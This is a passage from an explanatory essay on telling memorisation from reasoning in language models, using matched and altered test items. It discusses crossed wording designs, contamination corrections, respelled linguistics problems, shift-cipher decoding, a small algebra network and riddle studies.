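More pairs make the estimate of a gap more precise but cannot show whether it comes from memory or difficulty. Separating the two takes a second factor, the familiarity of the wording, which gives each matched set four members:

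- **Well-known wording, base item:** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents.
- **Well-known wording, changed item:** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1. The ball costs 10 cents.
- **New wording, base item:** A jug and its lid weigh 1.10 kg together, and the jug weighs 1 kg more than the lid. The lid weighs 50 g.
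- **New wording, changed item:** A jug and its lid weigh 1.10 kg together, and the jug weighs 1 kg. The lid weighs 100 g.

A model that has memorised the bat-and-ball puzzle may answer 5 cents to both of the first two. It has less reason to make the equivalent mistake with the jug. Suppose a large set of such problems gives these invented results:

| Wording | Base items | Changed items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
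| Well-known | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| New | 85% | 78% | 7 points |

The 7-point drop estimates how much harder the change makes a problem when the model has no familiar template to use. The drop on well-known wording is 13 points larger, which is evidence of a remembered template if the change is equally hard in both wordings. With 200 items in each of the four groups, and ignoring any precision gained from pairing, the 95% interval for this 13-point difference is about 3 to 23 points.

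The table also shows that well-known wording helps on the base items (95% against 85%) but hurts on the changed ones (75% against 78%). Clearer wording should help on both, so such a reversal is strong evidence of memory, as in the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues. But detecting a true difference of 3 points would take roughly 3,000 items in each group.

### When the change is not equally hard

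The assumption can fail in either direction. A model that detects the change but treats it as a typing error, the possibility Yan and colleagues tested, will do worse mainly on the well-known wording. Confusing new wording can obscure the altered condition, which would enlarge the 7-point drop and hide the effect of memory.

New wording can also make a problem easier. Zhou and colleagues compared MATH problems with verified rewrites of them. The small model Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level, but some other models improved, often because the rewrite stated the conditions more clearly. If a rewrite clarifies the changed condition, the drop on new wording will be too small and the estimate of memory too large.

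One remedy is to measure how the wording affects solvers that have not memorised the originals. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed 74 versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on leaked test questions. They calculated the difference between each version's accuracy on original and paraphrased questions, then subtracted the same difference for the Llama 2 model it came from.

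The subtraction was essential on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, because the paraphrases were harder than the originals. Even models that had not trained on leaked questions scored about 21 points higher on the originals. After the subtraction, the average advantage on originals was 18.7 points for eight models trained on the leaked test and −1.2 points for two trained only on legitimate data.

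The method missed models that had trained on the paraphrases. After the correction, these models scored 9.1 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases. A third set of newly written questions revealed this training, because the models scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new questions. The "new" wording in a crossed design therefore has to be new to the model, not just different from the original. The subtraction would also hide any memory Llama 2 had of the public questions.

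### Percentage points and log-odds

Which of two drops is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or odds. In the table above, the odds of success fall from 19 to 3 on well-known wording, a factor of 6.3, and from 5.7 to 3.5 on new wording, a factor of 1.6. The drop in percentage points is also larger on the well-known wording. But suppose the results had been 98% to 92% on well-known wording and 85% to 75% on new wording. The drop on the well-known wording would be smaller in percentage points (6 against 10) but larger in odds (a factor of 4.3 against 1.9), so only the odds would show a sign of a remembered template.

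Neither scale is right in general. If the change adds one step that the model gets wrong a fixed share of the time, accuracy should fall by the same proportion in both wordings, so proportional change is a third scale. The same problem arises in psychology, where *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that two effects can add up on one scale and appear to interact on another.

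Economists call this subtraction of one change from another "difference in differences". Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, found that the method's key assumption holds on every scale essentially only if some of the population is as good as randomly assigned between the groups and the rest would show no change over time without the treatment. A test builder can get close to the first condition by making the two wordings equally easy for solvers with no memory of either. Researchers can then compare the changed items directly, and a lower score on the well-known wording is evidence of memory on any scale. If the wordings can't be made equally easy, researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four accuracies.

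### Familiar languages in unfamiliar spelling

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied how familiar problems were while keeping their structure. It took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which pupils work out the rules of a language from a few translated examples, and added up to six respelled versions of each. With the originals, this gave 6,995 questions with answers.

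Random respelling could destroy the rule that a solver has to find. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The respelling can swap one pair of vowels for another but must keep each pair together. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved every problem.

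The best scores fell from about 59% on the originals to 48% on the respelled versions. Knowledge of the languages explains some of this drop. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, for example by translating "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, but only 2% of the respelled ones. Scores also fell especially far for some widely spoken languages, by 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one. Memorised answers are a less likely cause, because scores fell by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online.

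Respelling may also make the problems harder. In a randomised trial of 172 people on six of the easier problems, scores were 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions. On those six problems, the models lost 8.6 points on average, but reasoning models lost 5.8, about the same as people. For reasoning models, unfamiliar letter patterns alone could explain the loss on these problems. The trial doesn't show how much harder respelling makes the more difficult problems.

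Another possible cause is that respelled words break into unusual tokens. Forcing one model to read letter by letter did not improve its score on respelled problems, but the model solved under 9% of even the original problems, so this is weak evidence against that cause.

All of these versions keep the original rule, so they fill only the base column of a crossed design. The changed items would need a different rule in both spellings, such as a Turkish ending of -süz after e or i. A model that relied on its knowledge of Turkish would still answer -siz in ordinary spelling, and a researcher could record that in advance as the predicted wrong answer.

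### New automata that are also larger

In *Beyond Memorization*, familiarity and difficulty change together. Shelat, Raval and colleagues asked three models to design finite automata, which process a string by moving between a fixed number of states. The models answered all 50 questions about definitions correctly. They then attempted 90 exercises with published solutions and 180 new ones, of which the researchers wrote 60 by hand and generated 120 from random automata.

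| Model | Published exercises | New exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |

The percentages don't match the stated numbers of exercises. For instance, 84.2% of 90 is 75.8, which isn't a whole number. The unrounded figure for GPT-5.1 is 20.67%, which matches 31 correct out of 150 but no whole number out of 180. The drops are too large for these mismatches to matter much, but the new exercises were also more complex.

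The paper's own example shows the difference. All three models solved a published exercise about strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is a, but all failed a new one in which the fourth-to-last symbol must be a and bb must not appear before any a. The smallest automaton for the published exercise has 8 states, because it only has to remember the last three symbols, while the smallest for the new one has 17.

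The study therefore compares familiar, simpler problems with new, more complex ones and leaves out the other two combinations. New exercises with about 8 states would show the effect of novelty, and published exercises with about 17 would show the effect of size. The effect of prompting also suggests that not every failure came from a missing template. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was prompted to try four standard construction methods, its score on the new exercises rose from 29.3% to 54.0%. GPT-5.1 improved by only 3.4 points.

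One of the reported errors is better evidence that a model applied a familiar pattern. The expression a\*(a+b)(a+b)\*a, where \* means any number of repetitions and + means "or", describes strings of at least two symbols that end in a. A model read it as the standard exercise "ending with a", which would also accept the single letter a. The correct automaton needs three states, one more than the familiar one, so its size is unlikely to explain the mistake.

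## What a gap between matched items proves about reasoning

When a model treats an unfamiliar expression as "ending with a", the cause of the mistake is fairly clear. Most gaps between matched items have several possible causes, and researchers who agree on the scores still disagree about how to interpret them.

### Four readings

On one reading, a model that solves a problem but fails a near-copy of it is relying on pattern matching. Fodor accepts that people also make mistakes on problems they understand, through lapses of attention or limits on working memory, but argues that models fail because they learn superficial heuristics "while failing to learn the underlying structure of the problem".

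Another possible explanation is that models do reason, but unreliably. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, describe noisy reasoning as a sound step-by-step procedure in which any step can go wrong. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, accuracy is qⁿ. Two matched items with the same number of steps should then be equally hard, and across pairs where a model solves only one item, it should solve each version about equally often.

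Prabhakar and colleagues argue for "a reasonable middle-ground", in which models both reason and rely on memory. Shalyt and colleagues conclude from ASyMOB that the strongest models have begun to generalise, which would suggest a shift towards reasoning.

Other critics blame the test. FrontierMath and the widely used *Humanity's Last Exam* are both expert tests with errors in their answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

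| Reading | Where errors fall | What wrong answers look like | What should shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Changed items that resemble well-known problems | The familiar problem's answer, run after run | Unfamiliar wording |
| Error-prone reasoning | Items with more steps, whatever their wording | Scattered slips | Fewer steps |
| A mixture that shifts with capability | Both places | Both kinds | A stronger model, or more room to reason |
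| Faulty test | Items with a wrong key or two meanings | A defensible answer that strong models share | Repairing the items |

Several models may give the same "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong or because they memorised that answer, so someone has to check the mathematics before deciding which.

### Decoding shifted letters

Prabhakar and colleagues looked for a task on which memory and noisy reasoning would produce opposite results. They chose shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. "Stay" becomes "efmk" with a shift of 12 and "fgnl" with a shift of 13.

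A solver can decode a shift cipher by counting backwards or forwards, so a shift of 25 takes only one step forward per letter. A shift of 13 takes 13 steps in either direction, more than any other shift. It is also by far the most common shift online, because forums use it to hide spoilers. A model that reasons through the steps but sometimes makes errors should therefore do worst at 13, while a model that relies on memorisation should do unusually well there.

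The researchers gave GPT-4 seven-letter strings ranging from common words ("mariner") to nonsense ("xcbrouw") and told it to decode them one letter at a time. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew and recovered for shifts near 25, as noisy reasoning predicts. But accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13 and was higher for common words than for nonsense at the same shift. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

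GPT-4's written steps show that the probability of the answer had its effect when the model combined the decoded letters into a final answer. With a shift of 13, it decoded every letter correctly for 16 of 100 common words and 16 of 100 nonsense strings, but its final answers were right for 70 of the words and only 26 of the strings. A model that favours likely words may turn the decoded letters S, T, A, Z into STAY, which corrects the mistake when the answer is a real word. With a shift of 4, the same tendency lowered accuracy on nonsense strings. GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 strings but gave the right final answer for only 8.

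GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. The letter task also requires knowing each letter's position in the alphabet. Supplying those positions improved the results, but the jump at 13 remained. When the prompt told GPT-4 to think of each decoded letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the same level as without written steps. So the written steps were useful, even though the final answer did not always follow them.

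The study covers one task and models from 2023 and 2024, but its results are hard to explain as either pure recall or pure step-by-step reasoning.

### A cancellation rule inside a small network

We can only infer a model's internal procedure from its behaviour. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer network small enough to examine directly. It learnt to predict products in finite groups, which are sets whose elements combine by fixed rules, like remainders under addition. The researchers used letters for the elements and reassigned them in every sequence, so the network could not memorise what any letter meant.

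One sequence contains the facts pp = e, pn = f, pf = p, ee = n and ae = f, and the network has to complete pe. In a group, multiplying p by different elements always gives different results. This is the cancellation law, a different matter from the cancelling terms in the opening equations. The law means that pe cannot be e, f or p, and ee = n rules out n in the same way. Of the five letters, only a is left. (The letters p, e, a, n and f here behave like the remainders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0 after division by 5, and 1 + 2 = 3.)

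On sequences built to require this kind of elimination, the network was right 97% of the time with 50 facts and 92% with 100. Todd and colleagues then looked for the parts of its internal state that record which letters are candidates and which the facts have eliminated. When they copied the candidate part from one sequence into another, the network gave the answer the rule predicts for the combination in 99.8% of cases. They had trained their search to find a part with this effect, so the result is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would be. However, they could also read the candidate letters from that part.

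The same network uses a heuristic. One component finds an earlier fact such as ba = c and promotes c as the answer to ab, even in groups where the order matters and c is wrong. The network was also right only about 60% of the time when it had to chain facts using associativity, the rule that (ab)c = a(bc).

A network trained only to predict the next symbol can therefore learn a rule about structure, which refutes the strongest form of the pattern-matching view. But it learnt that rule in a setting where letters have no fixed meaning, whereas large models train on text full of recurring phrases and problems.

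### Following the answer or the reasoning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, asked whether large models depend more on a known answer or on a line of reasoning. (A different team had Qwen complete MATH-500 problems.) Wu, Zhang and colleagues used the 158 changed items from *Recitation over Reasoning* and added different kinds of help to the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for the five models tested on every version, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

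| Help in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that includes the correct answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9% |
| The same reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| None | 28.6% |
| The correct answer, with reasoning from the base item | 56.6% |
| The base item's answer, with correct reasoning | 41.4% |
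| The base item's answer and reasoning | 8.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models' memory is anchored mainly to answers, and that much of their apparent reasoning may be rationalisation after the fact. Giving models the correct answer helped more than giving them correct reasoning. Across all ten models in the study, accuracy was 84.75% with the answer in the prompt and 28.17% without it. Only about a fifth of the responses to prompts that included the answer mentioned that it had been given.

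But a model can score on these prompts by copying the answer, which requires no memory of the problem from training. The table also shows that supplying the reasoning with the answer masked doubled accuracy compared with no help. Correct reasoning raised accuracy to 41.4% even when it came with a wrong answer, so models sometimes followed the argument and rejected the answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the answer is artificial. Their experiment measures how models weigh evidence in a prompt, and is less informative about what they do when solving a problem alone.

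### People and models on the same riddles

In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, models did better on the genuine riddles and people did better on the altered copies.

The people's scores could come from always taking questions literally, which works well on the copies and badly on the riddles but requires no flexibility. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues recorded how often each group looked for a trick or an unusual interpretation. People did so on 63.3% of the riddles and 11.6% of the copies, and models on 82.7% and 49.7%. Both groups looked for tricks less often on the copies, but the drop was larger for people (about 52 percentage points) than for models (33). Among the models' wrong answers to the copies, 90.8% came from looking for a trick.

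One could object that expecting a trick is rational, since nearly every riddle in the training data has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever this behaviour is called, the models did not check whether the question needed a trick. This is true of many responses but not of all the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word from their openings, but Claude answered 34.6% of the copies correctly and Gemini answered 86.0%. A model can therefore know a riddle well and still read its copy correctly.

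People do not always do better than models on near-copies of a problem. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect and found similar mistakes in people and in 46 open models. Failing a near-copy therefore does not prove that a solver cannot reason, unless we also accept that many people cannot.

### Random slips and stronger models

Rewording a question can test whether random slips explain a model's errors. If they do, rewording should change the result no more often than repeating the question verbatim.

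Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five attempts at each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers differed in correctness more often across wordings than across repeated attempts at one wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated attempts. Human checkers agreed with 97–98% of the automatic judgements about whether wordings were equivalent. Random slips alone therefore can't explain the models' errors, although some wordings may be harder to follow even when they mean the same thing.

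Models that are similarly sensitive to wording may be so for different reasons. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), small edits that preserved the meaning of problems changed the answers of three open models in 28.8% to 45.1% of cases. The models were similar in size, but their failures looked different internally.

If models rely less on memory and more on reasoning as they become more capable, stronger models should have smaller gaps. Stronger models did have smaller gaps on the weather traps of Ran and colleagues. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models without an active chain of thought did worst on disguised versions of famous probability puzzles. Several models also answered "switch" in a Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle about choosing between doors, even though it had been altered so that staying was the right choice.

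Other results do not follow this pattern. *MedEinst* (2026) tested medical diagnosis with cases altered so that the familiar diagnosis was wrong, and found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to this trap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the better models on ordinary cases but gave the familiar diagnosis in 60.9% of the altered ones. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a misleading detail to graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 points whether or not a model reasoned by default. Models without a reasoning mode tended to settle on one wrong answer, which looked more like a fixed heuristic, while reasoning models wavered between answers, which looked more like noise.

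*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. The stronger of its four models handled surface changes well, but all four remained fragile when instructions conflicted or a problem had an impossible premise. As models become more capable, some kinds of gap seem to close much sooner than others.

### Open theorems and easy questions

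AI systems proved open theorems in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written, so recall alone does not explain everything these systems do. They may still recall many of the techniques they combine.

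Such results do not guarantee reliability on easy questions, because a system searching for a proof has to succeed only once. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof, which a proof checker can identify. Someone with an easy question usually asks once and has no checker.

Humanity's First Exam measures this everyday kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three versions that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

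The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the versions in a family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

That drop is not evidence of memorised patterns. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will give four correct answers in a row only 88.5% of the time, and longer runs less often. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so misreading a picture was more common than choosing the wrong method.

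The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores still show that a model can contribute to advanced mathematics yet give inconsistent answers to questions most adults could solve.

### What passing and failing can establish

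A correct answer to a changed item is evidence that the model did not use a heuristic that would give a different answer. If a model answers "every x" to the opening equation in which the x terms cancel, it did not just divide by the number in front of x. But it may have used another heuristic that happens to work there, so ruling out one heuristic with one matched set doesn't show that the model uses none.

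A model can even pass by reasoning less. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) examined why a certain kind of training made models' final answers more robust to altered operations. The models' written derivations were less accurate than their answers. The researchers checked whether the models had ignored the alterations or silently corrected them, found that neither explained the difference, and concluded that the models had fallen back on pattern recognition.

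A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because more things can cause it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a memorised heuristic gets a changed item wrong 90% of the time, and a model that reasons but sometimes slips gets it wrong 30% of the time. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the heuristic by only 3. Now suppose the heuristic leads to one particular wrong answer 85% of the time, and the reasoning model gives that answer 2% of the time. Seeing that answer multiplies the odds by more than 40, which is why trap items are worth the extra work. Both calculations assume that the answer key is correct.

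Even repeated failure does not show that a model lacks an ability. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic of a shift cipher with numbers but failed with letters. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, the typical model's answers to between a fifth and a quarter of GSM8K and MATH-500 questions were correct for some wordings and incorrect for others. These failures show that a model does not use its ability dependably, which matters to anyone relying on its answers but is a narrower claim than "it cannot reason".

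### Structure or a wider template

Developers can train models on matched sets, and good results afterwards could mean that a model has learnt the structure or only a template that covers more cases. In the opening equation that is true for every x, the brackets begin 3(2x and 2(3x, so the same two numbers appear in swapped positions. A model trained on many equations like it might learn that swapped numbers mean "every x". Three equations can separate that rule from the mathematics:

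- 3(2x + 5) − 2(3x − 4) = 23 has swapped numbers and is true for every x.
- 4(3x + 1) − 6(2x − 5) = 34 has no swapped numbers but is also true for every x.
- 3(2x + 5) + 2(3x − 4) = 19 has swapped numbers but the single solution x = 1.

A model that relies on the swap will get only the first kind right. If training then includes the other two kinds, the model may learn a better rule and eventually multiply out the brackets and compare the x terms. That is also a template, but it works for every equation in the family, so calling it mere pattern matching would be misleading. Success on these equations would not show whether the model also checks for cancellation in other kinds of problem, such as the limit of (sin x − x + x³/5)/x⁵.

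A model trained on variants of a problem can still fail closely related problems. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a Llama model on the Alice problem, but it still failed a related problem with a brother named Bob. Fodor also cites evidence that models can learn the form of a test as well as its items, which raised GPT-3 models' scores on older tests by about 20 points compared with newer ones.

The network built by Todd and colleagues is a more encouraging example. It was nearly perfect on groups of eight elements left out of its training. It failed on arbitrary multiplication tables, but no method could succeed there, because the known products give no information about the missing ones. The network first learnt to copy earlier answers, and only later to eliminate candidates. A test midway through training would have shown it relying on copying. If most of the test questions could be answered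 by copying, the test might also have missed the later shift to elimination.

Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether training on altered riddles would make models search less for tricks, and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles. Researchers could run the same experiment in mathematics by training a model on equations in which the x terms sometimes cancel, then testing it on limits and integrals without mentioning cancellation in the prompt. A second model, trained on the same number of ordinary equations, would show how much of any improvement came from extra practice at algebra.
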